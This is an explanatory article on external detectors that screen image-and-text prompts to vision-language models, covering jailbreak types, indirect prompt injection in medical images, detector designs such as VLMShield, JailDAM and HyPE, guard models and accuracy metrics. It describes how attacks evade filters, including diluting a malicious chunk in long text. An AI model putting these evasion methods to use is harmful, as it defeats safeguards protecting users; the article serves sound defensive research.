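# Screening prompts to vision-language models with an external detector: design, accuracy and delay

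## What an external detector does and what it has to catch

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text and produces text. People use VLMs to ask about photographs, read documents and interpret medical scans. The whole input, usually one image and one piece of text, is the prompt. Most prompts are ordinary, but some are malicious, meaning that their author wants the model to produce something harmful or forbidden and may ask for it openly or in disguise. An external detector is a separate program that checks each prompt before the model answers and either lets it through or blocks it, without using the model's internal computations. Developers also train VLMs to refuse harmful requests, so the detector is an extra safeguard. Much of the reason for adding one is that images can make that training less effective.

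### From image and text to answer

*Efficient Inference for Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of a VLM into three stages. In the encoding stage, an image encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. An adapter then converts these lists into visual tokens, which have the same form as the tokens (words or parts of words) that a language model reads. According to the survey, the visual part of a prompt is roughly 576 to more than 4,000 tokens long, usually far more than the text.

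The next step is prefill, in which the VLM's language model processes all the visual and textual tokens in one pass and stores intermediate results for later use. The attention computation in this pass grows with the square of the number of tokens, so doubling the prompt's length roughly quadruples it.

In the last stage, decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the prompt and on everything written so far. Total time is therefore the encoding time, plus the prefill time, plus the number of output tokens multiplied by the time per token. Encoding and prefill determine the time to first token, which is the wait before the answer begins to appear. A safeguard that decides before decoding begins can stop a harmful answer before the model writes any of it.

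### Why an image can weaken safety training

A language model that refuses a harmful written request may comply when a picture conveys part of the request. In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA-1.5-13B, an open VLM built on the language model Vicuna-13B. Its rate of harmful answers on a standard test set rose by 28.36% when images instead of text conveyed the harmful content.

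To find out why, they built matched pairs of prompts: an image with a text, and the same text with a written caption in place of the image. They then trained simple classifiers to tell safe requests from unsafe ones using the hidden states (the numbers a network computes internally as it processes a prompt) of two smaller VLMs. The classifiers were about 90% accurate on the captioned versions but only about 65% accurate on the versions with images, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier trained on text and then applied to images labelled about 95% of the safe requests as safe, but also about 70% of the unsafe ones. The images had shifted the hidden states towards those of safe requests, and the models complied more often when the shift was larger. The link between the shift and compliance is a correlation, and both models are now old.

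Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Awareness Injection*, found a compatible result in the newer Qwen2-VL by comparing visual tokens with the model's representations of words for unsafe topics. The tokens resembled these representations less in successful attacks than in attacks the model refused, and the gap widened in the deeper layers. The researchers conclude that the language model can still recognize unsafe content, but the image weakens the signal that would activate this ability.

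*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of ten VLMs on 472 harmful intents, crossing eight image conditions with three kinds of question. When the typed text was openly harmful, five of the ten models refused more than 90% of the time, whatever image came with it. When the text was neutral and only the image was harmful, refusal rates ranged across models from 10.4% to 93.4% for pictures of harmful scenes, and from 61.7% to 100% for images showing the harmful request as written words. The models are evidently much better at recognising a harmful sentence in an image than a harmful scene.

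An ordinary image can also make a model more likely to answer harmfully. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?*, paired instructions with memes that people share, and found that models gave more harmful answers and refused less often than with the text alone.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attached a blank white image to requests and changed nothing else. On harmless questions about sensitive subjects, Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate rose from 12% to 63%, and GPT-4o mini's rose from 12% to 46%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate barely changed, and three open models showed no such increase. The blank image also lowered the rate of harmful answers on a matched harmful set by 5 to 18 percentage points. So the familiar claim that images weaken safety is too simple for recent models. An image can make a model more permissive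 or more cautious, and even a blank one can change its behavior. The model's own refusals are therefore an unreliable guide to what the user wants, which is a reason to have something else judge the prompt.

### The kinds of malicious prompt

Suppose a bakery runs a VLM assistant for its customers and forbids it to reveal a secret bread recipe. A customer uploads a photo of the loaf and openly asks, "give me the secret recipe". *VLMShield* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a direct malicious attack. It uses the word jailbreak for prompts that hide or disguise the request, and divides jailbreaks by whether the trick is in the image or in the text. The paper's detector is a small classifier that works on numerical summaries of the image and the text.

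The customer might instead write the question on a card, photograph the card and type "please answer this". A filter that reads only typed text will let this pass, because nothing in those words is objectionable. Discarding all writing in images would be a poor remedy. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) points out that, for VLMs in wearable devices, text in a scene often helps the model do its job. The user may be asking about a shop sign or the label on a bottle, for example.

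An altered image is harder for a person to spot. The photo of the loaf looks normal, but someone has changed its pixel values slightly to make the model more likely to reveal the recipe. An attacker can also disguise text, for example by writing the request for the recipe with special symbols, odd formatting or a code, so that a filter looking for plain wording fails to recognise it.

Some prompts are harmful only because of how the image and text combine. A photo of wild toadstools and the question "how long should I fry these for dinner?" are each harmless alone, but answering with a cooking time could poison somebody. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced SIUO, a test set of such pairs. Two commercial services' safety filters, used to confirm that the inputs looked harmless, passed 94.76% and 95.96% of them. For a detector, that is a miss rate of around 95%, at least with filters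 of that generation. The models did not make up for these misses, as 13 of the 15 tested gave safe responses less than half the time and the best, GPT-4V, did so about 53% of the time.

A later benchmark, HoliSafe, sorts prompts by where the harm lies. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes HoliSafe's unsafe classes as having harm in the image, in the text, in both, or only in their combination. A detector that checks image and text separately can in principle handle all of these except the last.

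The toadstool question is also hard to classify as "malicious". *VLMGuard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a malicious prompt by its intent to induce unsafe behaviour in the model, and the hungry forager has no such intent. Whether a detector should flag the question depends on the rule used to label its training data. A detector trained to find bad intent is not making an error when it passes this prompt, but the forager is still unprotected.

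Finally, in indirect prompt injection, the user is innocent and the image comes from someone else. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) studies this kind of attack in text, where the attacker controls some outside content that the model has to process, but not the user's task, the model or the detector. For images, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, overlaid the false message "No bleeding detected" on surgical video in which bleeding was visible. The overlay reduced accuracy in recognising the bleeding from 100% to 77% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 100% to 42% for Qwen 2.5-VL. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* reports 594 attacks on four VLMs, using text in medical images that human observers would not readily notice, and all four models were susceptible.

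"No bleeding detected" is an ordinary medical phrase. It is harmful here only because it is false and in the wrong place, so a detector trained to look for weapons, drugs or abuse will not flag it.

### Where the detector stands

The detector gives each prompt a score, which the system compares with a threshold. If the score is below the threshold, the prompt goes to the protected model, which answers as it would without a detector. Otherwise, the system blocks the prompt and the protected model never runs. The detector can be a small classifier, as in VLMShield, or a guard model, which is a whole second model trained or instructed to sort prompts into safe and unsafe.

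Other safeguards act at other points. An internal detector, such as VLMGuard or *SALLIE* (2026), reads the protected model's hidden states. *SALLIE* runs the prompt through the model once and decides from the resulting hidden states, before decoding. An output monitor inspects the model's answer. Qi and colleagues give the example of ECSO, which checks the answer and has the model write a new one if the check finds it unsafe. A protective system prompt adds a reminder of the safety rules to the user's request and leaves the judgement to the model.

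| Safeguard | What it examines | When it can act | What it needs from the protected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| External detector | The prompt | Before the model starts | Nothing |
| Internal detector | Hidden states | During or after prefill | Access to its internals |
| Output monitor | The answer | Once there is some answer to read | The answer |
| Protective system prompt | Nothing | While the model answers | Willingness to follow the reminder |

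The timing of a check matters most when the harm cannot be undone. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* notes that a method relying on response tokens cannot block generation before it begins. If the model can use tools, a check on the prompt can run before any tool call.

Papers differ slightly in what they call "external". Qi and colleagues use the word for every method that works without the model's internals, including output monitors and protective prompts. Here, an external detector is only one that judges the prompt. Some systems are partly external. *DE-FIVE* (2026) combines a detector that uses frequency patterns in the image file with another that reads representations inside the VLM's image encoder. Only the first is external, and it does not process the text, so it could not assess the toadstool question.

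A company that rents a closed model over the internet may have to use an external detector, because it can see the model's prompts and answers but not its hidden states. Fang and colleagues therefore evaluated their internal method, which reads hidden states, on open-weight models.

Another reason to use an external detector is that an organisation running several VLMs can put the same one in front of all of them, and its decisions will not depend on which model it protects. Qi and colleagues tested VLMShield in front of LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With both models, it let through 96.33% of benign prompts from one test set and took 0.34 seconds per prompt. They also tested an earlier version of VLMGuard, from 2024, which has to read each model's hidden states. It let through 95.00% of the benign prompts and took 2.33 seconds per prompt on LLaVA, compared with 96.08% and 1.95 seconds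 on Qwen.

Because the detector and the model are separate programs, a team can also retrain the detector for a new kind of attack without changing the model, or replace the model without rebuilding the detector.

Because an external detector works independently of the protected model, it has no information about what the model would have done, so it does unnecessary work on prompts that the model would have refused anyway. It also cannot correct the model's excessive caution, so the model may still refuse a benign prompt that the detector passes. Zhang and colleagues used no detector or other defence in their blank-image experiments, so every needless refusal came from the models.

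### Counting right and wrong decisions

A detector that says yes or no has four possible outcomes. It can block a malicious prompt (a true positive), allow a malicious prompt (a false negative, or miss), block a benign prompt (a false positive, or false alarm) or allow a benign prompt (a true negative). Here is an invented test with 100 prompts, 20 of them malicious:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
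|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompts | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Benign prompts | 4 | 76 | 80 |

Benign accuracy is the share of benign prompts that the detector allows, here 76 of 80, or 95%. The false positive rate is the share of benign prompts that it blocks, 4 of 80, or 5%. The miss rate is the share of malicious prompts that it allows, 2 of 20, or 10%. Overall accuracy would be 94 of 100, but papers do not always use "accuracy" in this sense. Qi and colleagues, for instance, use it for benign accuracy alone.

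F1 squeezes two other quantities into one number. Precision is the share of blocked prompts that really were malicious (18 of 22, about 82%). Recall is the share of malicious prompts that the detector blocked (18 of 20, or 90%), which is one minus the miss rate. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.86

F1 depends on the mix of malicious and benign prompts in the test. If the number of benign prompts rises from 80 to 1,000 and the detector's error rates stay the same, it produces 50 false alarms and 18 correct blocks, and F1 drops to about 0.41. Two F1 scores are therefore comparable only if the tests contained similar proportions of malicious prompts.

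All these figures are for one threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate malicious from benign prompts without setting a threshold. It is the share of all possible pairs of one malicious and one benign prompt in which the malicious prompt has the higher score, with ties counting half. The example has 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. If the malicious prompt scores higher in 1,520 of them and lower in the rest, the AUROC is 0.95. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give about 0.5. AUROC is useful for comparing scoring methods, but an operator cannot use it alone to predict how many customers will face a false alarm.

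Many papers report an "attack success rate", but they don't all define it the same way. Qi and colleagues define it as the share of malicious prompts that get past the defence, which for a detector is the miss rate. Zhang and colleagues, in the blank-image work, define it as the share of harmful prompts to which the model gives a harmful answer. The two rates can differ widely. In the example above, two malicious prompts get past the detector. If the protected model refuses one of them, the attack success rate is 10% by the first definition and 5% by the second. The 5% figure depends on both the detector and the model, so it would change with a different model.

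The ambiguity can arise within a single comparison. Qi and colleagues compare protective prompts and detectors by attack success rate, but a protective prompt blocks nothing, so its figure presumably reflects how the model answered. Elsewhere they report the two counts separately. In one test against attackers who knew how VLMShield works, 4.47% of the malicious prompts got through, and 18.09% of those drew harmful output, so 0.81% of the malicious prompts both passed the detector and drew harmful output.

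## Building a small classifier on image and text embeddings

A small classifier needs an input of fixed size, but prompts can range from a few words to several pages. Embeddings solve this problem. An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a neural network produces to represent a text or an image, with similar inputs getting similar lists. If malicious prompts tend to have different embeddings from benign ones, a small classifier can learn to separate them, while a large network that someone else has already trained does most of the processing.

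VLMShield turns each prompt into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and passes it to a three-layer network, which decides whether to block the prompt.

### CLIP and its 77-token limit

VLMShield's embeddings come from CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. OpenAI trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder together on pictures and captions, so that a picture and its own caption get similar embeddings and a mismatched pair gets dissimilar ones. Each encoder summarises its whole input in the final state of a special token, which in VLMShield is 768 numbers long.

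Qi and colleagues examined how the text embedding forms when the prompt asks whether a garage or a living room is bigger. In the early layers, the special token draws evenly on every word. By the last layer, it draws mostly on "bigger", "garage" and "living room". So the embedding keeps the subject of the question but may not keep the intent behind it. They also found that the special token was the main collector of information for every prompt, benign or malicious, so this measurement cannot explain how the two differ.

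CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens. Two of them mark the beginning and end, which leaves 75 for the text itself, or roughly 55 English words. A detector that cut off the rest would miss anything past that point in a prompt. VLMShield instead divides the text into chunks of 75 tokens. Each chunk after the first repeats the last 10 tokens of the one before it and adds 65 new ones, so that a phrase on a boundary is less likely to lose its meaning. A 500-token prompt needs eight chunks.

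### Combining the chunks

The text encoder gives each chunk its own embedding, e₁ to eₙ, and VLMShield has to merge these into one. It does so with a weighted average, in which a chunk that resembles the others gets more weight. The measure of resemblance is cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for embeddings at right angles:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

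The weight of chunk i is its mean cosine similarity to all the other chunks:

wᵢ = (sum of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all j ≠ i) / (n − 1)

The embedding of the whole text is then:

E_text = (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Suppose a customer of the bakery writes two chunks of friendly talk about baking and a third that demands the secret recipe. Here are invented embeddings for them, with two numbers each instead of 768:

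| Chunk | Embedding | Similarity to the other two | Weight | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (baking) | (1, 0) | 0.96 and 0 | 0.48 | 39% |
| 2 (baking) | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 and 0.28 | 0.62 | 50% |
| 3 (the demand) | (0, 1) | 0 and 0.28 | 0.14 | 11% |

The weighted average is about (0.87, 0.25), compared with (0.65, 0.43) for a plain average. The demand makes up a third of the plain average but only a ninth of the weighted one, because it is unlike the rest of the text.

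Qi and colleagues chose this weighting because they thought the most central content usually carries the prompt's main intent. That assumption is reasonable when the whole prompt is about the harmful request, but poor when the request is a small part of a long text. The researchers acknowledge in their failure analysis that a majority of benign chunks can outweigh a malicious one. In a test aimed at this step, the miss rate rose from 0.48% in the mildest version to 8.73% in the hardest. Many of the missed prompts no longer worked on the protected model, so in the hardest version 3.82% of the malicious prompts both passed the detector and drew harmful output. An innocent user could run into the same weakness by pasting in a long document in which someone else has planted an instruction.

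Much of this dilution would happen with any average. If nine of ten chunks have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.5 to the tenth, the tenth makes up 10% of a plain average and about 7% of the weighted one. A designer could avoid dilution by scoring each chunk separately and blocking the prompt if any chunk scores too high, but this would cause more false alarms on long prompts. If each benign chunk had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a prompt of ten benign chunks would have a chance of nearly 10%.

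When a text has only one chunk, there are no others to compare it with and the formula gives a weight of zero divided by zero, so the program has to use the chunk's embedding as it is. With two chunks, both weights equal the same cosine and the result is a plain average. The weighting therefore makes a difference only with three or more chunks, or texts of more than 140 tokens.

Finally, VLMShield joins the text and image embeddings end to end into one list of 1,536 numbers. The two halves are not combined until they reach the classifier's layers. In principle, the classifier could learn that an image of toadstools and a question about frying are dangerous together even though each is harmless alone, if its training data contained such cases.

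To check that each part of the procedure was necessary, Qi and colleagues plotted the embeddings of benign and malicious prompts with the long text cut off, with the image left out, and with the text left out. The two kinds of prompt overlapped more in all three versions than in the full one. The researchers give no detection rates for these comparisons, so it is unclear how many more attacks a text-only classifier would miss.

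### The network and its training data

The classifier's layers reduce the 1,536 numbers to 1,024, then 512, then 2. Each layer multiplies its input by learned weights and adds learned constants. Between layers, the network replaces negative numbers with zero. A softmax function then converts the two remaining numbers into the probabilities that the prompt is benign or malicious. The default threshold is 0.5.

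This network has about 2.1 million parameters, compared with roughly 7 billion in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the models it protects. CLIP is far larger than the classifier but does not need retraining.

The data come from three collections:

| Source | Label | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT4V-Caption | Benign | 16,000 |
| CC3M | Benign | 6,000 |
| JailbreakV-28K, text-based jailbreaks | Malicious | 16,000 |
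| JailbreakV-28K, image-based jailbreaks | Malicious | 6,400 |

That makes 22,000 benign and 22,400 malicious prompts. Qi and colleagues set aside a random 20% for testing, which leaves 35,520 for training. During training, the network minimises the cross-entropy loss, where y is 1 for a malicious prompt and 0 for a benign one, and p is the network's probability that the prompt is malicious:

L = −(average over all prompts of [y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)])

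A malicious prompt to which the network assigns a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum. If the network assigns it 0.1, it adds 2.3, so confident mistakes add the most. Training goes through the data five times in batches of 32 and switches off a random half of the hidden units at each step, so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them.

All the malicious prompts come from one collection and all the benign ones from two others, so the network could partly be learning to tell the collections apart. *JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that JailbreakV-28K's creators produced its 20,000 text-based jailbreaks from 2,000 harmful requests, or about ten versions of each. Because the data were split at random, versions of the same request almost certainly fall on both sides. A low miss rate on the held-out 20% then shows that the network recognises new wordings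 of requests in its training data, which is easier than recognising new requests.

### Testing the design choices

Qi and colleagues varied one design choice at a time and measured the results on two sets of prompts. The benign set was MM-Vet, 218 questions that test what VLMs can do with images. The malicious set was text-based jailbreaks from JailbreakV-28K.

| Version | Benign accuracy | Miss rate | Detection time |
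|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 75-token chunks, 10-token overlap, similarity weighting, ViT-L/14 | 96.33% | 0.00% | 0.34 s |
| 50-token chunks | 96.33% | 0.00% | 0.37 s |
| No overlap | 96.28% | 0.47% | 0.30 s |
| 5-token overlap | 96.30% | 0.36% | 0.33 s |
| 20-token overlap | 96.36% | 0.00% | 0.47 s |
| Plain average | 96.30% | 1.46% | Not reported |
| Max-pooling | 94.29% | 5.39% | Not reported |
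| ViT-H/14 | 97.04% | 0.00% | 0.57 s |
| SigLIP-L | 95.17% | 3.05% | 0.35 s |

Max-pooling takes the largest value at each of the 768 positions across all chunks. It keeps extreme values but can produce a list that corresponds to no real text, and it did worst here. The researchers also measured the distance between the benign and malicious embeddings with maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero for identical distributions. It was 0.835 with similarity weighting, 0.692 with a plain average and 0.507 with max-pooling, which ranks the methods in the same order as their miss rates.

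The last two rows replace the encoder. ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14 are the large and huge versions of CLIP's image network, and both split images into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. SigLIP-L resembles CLIP but has a different training objective, which Qi and colleagues suspect explains its higher miss rate. The huge version took 68% longer than the large one and let through slightly more of the benign prompts.

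These comparisons rest on small differences in benign accuracy. One question out of 218 is worth 0.46 percentage points, and most of the differences are smaller than that. Even the gain from the huge encoder amounts to only one or two questions. Several of the figures, such as 96.30%, cannot come from a single pass over 218 questions. They may be averages of repeated runs, though the paper does not mention any.

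Most of MM-Vet's questions are also short enough to fit in one chunk, where overlap and weighting have no effect. The tests therefore give almost no information about false alarms on long benign prompts, such as a pasted contract. The malicious prompts were all text-based jailbreaks, so the encoder comparison is weak evidence of how the alternative encoders would handle altered images.

The timings are also odd. Splitting a long text into 50-token chunks produces about 63% more chunks than the standard setting, yet it added only 0.03 seconds. An overlap of 20 tokens produces about 18% more chunks and added 0.13 seconds. If the number of chunks determined the delay, the 50-token setting would have added more time than the overlap.

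The miss rates are better evidence. Some overlap seems to help, and max-pooling looks like a bad idea. Similarity weighting beat a plain average by 1.46 points on these jailbreaks, but a designer has to balance that gain against the method's tendency to discount a chunk that differs from the rest.

### Deciding by distance instead of with a network

Instead of training a classifier, some detectors measure how close a prompt's embedding lies to those of harmful and benign examples. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compares the two approaches on text. It fine-tunes a text encoder to move the embeddings of harmful prompts away from those of benign ones, then labels prompts either with a classifier or by distance to prototypes, which are points that stand for groups of prompts. The distance method was 0.30 percentage points less accurate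 than the classifier on two benchmarks, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, and 1.76 points less accurate on a third, BeaverTailsQA.

Once an encoder separates the two classes well, the final decision rule adds little. But the fine-tuning that produced this separation used harmful examples. VLMShield uses CLIP without fine-tuning, so its classifier has to learn the boundary from embeddings that were not trained to separate the classes.

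*DE-FIVE*, the partly external detector for images, needs no training and only 32 malicious images. It makes 50 copies of the incoming image, randomly masks 99% of each, and measures how masking changes the embedding by taking the difference between the copies' average embedding and the original's. It then computes the cosine similarity between this difference and the average difference for the 32 malicious images, and combines the result with its score for frequency patterns.

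On LLaVA-1.6, the combined score reached an AUROC of about 0.95, both for images carrying hidden instructions and for images altered to break the model's safety training (jailbreaks). The embedding part alone reached 0.92 for hidden instructions and 0.93 for jailbreaks, and the frequency part alone reached about 0.87 for both. The researchers used the test results to choose how to mix the two scores, and chose a different mix for each kind of attack. An operator does not know which kind is coming, but using the wrong one of the two mixes lowered the AUROC only slightly, by about 0.004 for hidden instructions and 0.022 for jailbreaks. The computation needed to encode 50 masked copies of every image may be a bigger obstacle, and the paper gives no timing for it.

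### JailDAM: a written policy in place of harmful examples

Collecting malicious prompts takes a lot of work, and the collection goes out of date as attackers change their methods. JailDAM instead works from a written policy on what the model must not help with and from ordinary prompts. Many organisations have such a policy and plenty of ordinary prompts, but no collection of malicious ones.

JailDAM first uses GPT-4o to turn each category in the policy into about 40 short concepts, such as "tracking pixels" and "biometric leaks" for privacy. CLIP converts each concept into an embedding, and JailDAM stores the embeddings as its memory. For each incoming prompt, JailDAM compares the text and the image with every concept and passes the scores through a softmax, so that they are positive and add up to one. The resulting scores show which unsafe concepts the prompt most resembles.

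The second component is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. Nian and colleagues trained it only on the profiles of safe prompts. It rebuilds unfamiliar profiles less accurately, so the detector uses the rebuilding error as its score. Training took 15 minutes.

Because of the softmax, a profile records only relative similarity. A prompt equally close to every concept produces the same flat profile as one equally far from all of them. JailDAM therefore tests for unusual patterns of similarity rather than strong similarity to forbidden content.

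The memory also changes during use. When an input triggers an update, JailDAM takes its embedding and subtracts a weighted sum of the most similar concepts. The remainder, which represents what the memory did not already cover, replaces the least-used concept. The paper is inconsistent about what triggers an update. According to the equation, it happens when the best match is strong, but according to the overview diagram's caption, it happens when similarity is low. Anyone rebuilding the method would have to check the code. In either case, no person confirms that the input was harmful, so ordinary traffic can rewrite the memory, and the detector's decision on a prompt can depend on earlier prompts.

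JailDAM reached an overall AUROC of 0.955 on 528 jailbreaks and 218 benign prompts from MM-Vet, compared with 0.851 for the next best method. Updating the memory improved detection on all three jailbreak sets, most of all on FigStep, which puts harmful instructions into images as written text. AUROC on FigStep rose from 0.838 to 0.945. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the paper's main results give 0.961 for FigStep, and its two figures for JailbreakV-28K are further apart, at 0.873 and 0.947. Performance rose steeply as the number of concepts per category increased from 5 to 15, levelled off until 40, and then fell slightly.

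### HyPE: a single learned radius

*Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) presents an even simpler detector, HyPE. It checks the text that people type into vision-language models, a term the paper uses broadly to include image generators and image search. HyPE does not read images, so it would miss the question that the bakery's customer has written on a card. It also has a limit of 77 tokens and no chunking, so it would miss the end of a long text.

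HyPE draws a boundary around benign prompts and treats everything outside it as harmful. It does this in hyperbolic space, a curved space that suits hierarchies because the room for new branches grows very quickly with distance from the centre. The embeddings come from HySAC, an earlier encoder trained to arrange safe and unsafe content in such a hierarchy.

A point in this space has one extra coordinate, x₀, which the others determine. If the curvature setting is 1 and the other coordinates form a list of length r, then x₀ = √(1 + r²), and the distance from the centre is:

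d = arccosh(x₀)

A prompt with r = 0.75 has x₀ = 1.25 and lies at a distance of about 0.69. One with r = 2.4 has x₀ = 2.6 and lies at a distance of about 1.61. If the boundary is at a distance of 1, HyPE passes the first prompt and flags the second. The decision depends only on the distance, not on the direction in which the prompt lies.

Training consists of choosing the radius R of the boundary. HyPE picks the R that minimises

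½R² + (1 / (nν)) × (sum of max(0, dᵢ − R) over all n benign training prompts)

The first term favours a small radius, and the second penalises benign prompts left outside. Setting the derivative to zero shows how the two balance: the share of training prompts outside the boundary is about ν × R. The researchers used ν = 0.0325, so if R came out at 1, about 3% of the benign training prompts would lie outside. A smaller ν gives a larger radius and fewer false alarms. (The paper's text describes the effect the other way round, but this is what its formula implies.)

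Maljkovic and colleagues trained HyPE on the safe half of ViSU, a set of paired safe and harmful texts. It reached an F1 of 0.98 on ViSU's test prompts and 0.95 on MMA, another paired set, and correctly classified 99% of the harmless captions in COCO, a well-known image collection, as harmless. It detected only 66% of the harmful prompts in I2P. On SneakyPrompt, its precision was 0.68, meaning that nearly a third of the prompts it flagged were harmless, and its F1 of 0.78 matched that of an older classifier. Against attackers with full knowledge of the detector, recall fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.12, although the prompts that escaped detection had lost much of their harmful meaning.

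HyPE can also trace a decision back to individual words, so an operator can check whether the detector is reacting to something relevant. VLMShield's score alone does not show which words influenced the decision.

HyPE learns its radius from benign prompts alone, but its encoder, HySAC, was trained on pairs of safe and unsafe content. That training is presumably why harmful prompts lie further out. JailDAM similarly takes its list of unsafe concepts from a language model that already contains a great deal of information about harm. Both methods still spare the operator the work of collecting attacks.

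### When harmful examples help

A classifier trained on both malicious and benign prompts learns the boundary between the examples it was given, so it may classify a new kind of attack as benign. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) reports that a small network trained on one attack separated it well from benign prompts but failed on attacks that weren't in its training data. A detector trained only on benign prompts kept an AUROC of about 0.88 or more across the unfamiliar settings. That detector isn't external, because it uses four numbers computed from the protected model's next-token probabilities, but the comparison is relevant to choosing training data for any detector.

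Detectors trained only on benign prompts have the opposite weakness, because they can mistake an unusual but harmless prompt for an attack. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) describes an independent test of JailDAM. In the original set-up, the benign prompts for training and testing came from the same source. When the researchers added benign prompts from other fields, including questions about medical scans, precision fell from 0.95 to 0.57. Part of that fall could reflect a larger share of benign prompts in the test, but AUROC, which does not depend on that share, also fell from 0.91 to 0.71. JailDAM still caught about 95% of the attacks, but it also treated unfamiliar medical questions as attacks.

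The same researchers then gave JailDAM a second autoencoder, trained on malicious prompts, and used the difference between the two reconstruction errors as the score. An unfamiliar but harmless prompt should produce a high error in both autoencoders, so the errors should partly cancel. Training on malicious prompts helped even in a test that included a type of attack held back from training. The AUROC rose from 0.789 to 0.915, and the share of attacks caught rose from 70.6% to 93.4%. The false positive rate fell only from 27.1% to 24.4%, which would still be too high for a service with mostly honest users.

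Training on both benign and malicious prompts does not make up for unsuitable embeddings. In that same test, a logistic regression trained on both kinds of prompt, using embeddings from FLAVA, a model that represents images and text jointly, caught only 37.6% of the attacks and flagged 18.0% of the benign prompts. The version of JailDAM with two autoencoders did much better using only CLIP, which is external, so the researchers go further than their evidence when they conclude that a detector has to use the protected model's hidden states.

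Whether to train a detector on benign prompts alone depends largely on how predictable those prompts are. The bakery's assistant gets questions about bread, opening hours and allergies, so a few weeks of ordinary traffic might cover most kinds of benign prompt, and training on those alone is a sensible start. A general-purpose assistant will receive medical scans, tax forms and holiday photographs that no sample covers, and a detector that flags anything unfamiliar would block too many of them. Its detector also needs malicious examples from several sources, and new ones as attacks change.

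## Using a second vision-language model as the detector

A guard model is a second VLM that receives a written policy together with the prompt and produces a verdict. The bakery can give it the rule about the secret recipe as a single sentence. A small classifier cannot use a written rule, so someone has to turn the rule into labelled examples or stored concepts, and repeat the work whenever the rule changes. A guard model can also read a forbidden question that a customer has written on a card, and can in principle connect a photo of toadstools with a question about frying them. However, it has billions of parameters and usually needs its own GPU (a processor for running neural networks).

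### From policy to verdict

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes the input for Llama Guard 4, the company's guard model with 12 billion parameters. The prompt starts with an instruction to check the user's messages for unsafe content, followed by a list of forbidden categories, the conversation with its images, and the required answer format. The model must write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the verdict is unsafe, the codes of the violated categories on the second, such as S2 for non-violent crimes. The same template can check the protected model's answers, so Llama Guard 4 can also serve as an output monitor.

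Other guard models return a probability, or write out their reasoning before the verdict. In every case the model first encodes the image and processes the whole input in prefill. It then computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit makes that token more likely to come next. If the guard is answering the question "does this prompt break the policy?", a score needs only the logits of "yes" and "no":

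s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

With logits of 2.0 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no", the score is about 0.82. The score depends only on the difference between the two logits. A threshold of 0.5 blocks the prompt whenever "yes" has the higher logit, and a threshold of 0.9 blocks it only when the "yes" logit is higher by at least about 2.2.

Llama Guard 4 normally gives a label, but an operator who runs it on their own machines can compute the same ratio from the first tokens of "unsafe" and "safe" to get an adjustable score. This does not work for operators who receive only the finished text.

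The formula ignores every token except "yes" and "no", so the score can mislead. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 3%, "no" 1% and other words the remaining 96%, the score is 0.75, although the model would probably have written neither. Fine-tuning on a fixed answer format should make this rare. The risk is greater with a general model that is only prompted to answer yes or no.

The logits depend on every input token, including those of the policy, so changing the policy can change the verdict without changing the weights. For example, one of Llama Guard 4's default categories forbids specialised medical, legal and financial advice. If a clinic deleted that category, a question about a drug's dosage would no longer match anything on the list. Whether the verdict changes depends on the training. The model may have learned to apply the policy it receives, or it may have learned a fixed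 idea of what is unsafe, in which case the policy has little effect.

### Three fine-tuned classifiers

Meta built Llama Guard 4 by cutting down Llama 4 Scout. Each layer of Scout has sixteen specialised sub-networks, called experts, and one shared expert. According to Hugging Face, Meta removed the specialised experts from each layer, kept the shared one, and trained the resulting model on safety data, with three text-only examples for every one that included images. The model judges text and images together. Meta does not intend it for images alone and recommends it only for English text.

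Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) designed LlavaGuard to clean datasets and check the output of image generators. It judges only images, so as an external detector it would not check the prompt's text. It comes in versions with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The training set has just 4,571 samples, based on images that people labelled by hand. The verdict is a structured record with a rating, one of nine categories (or "not applicable") and a rationale. The rating comes first, so the rationale cannot influence it, and an operator can save time by stopping the model before it writes the rationale.

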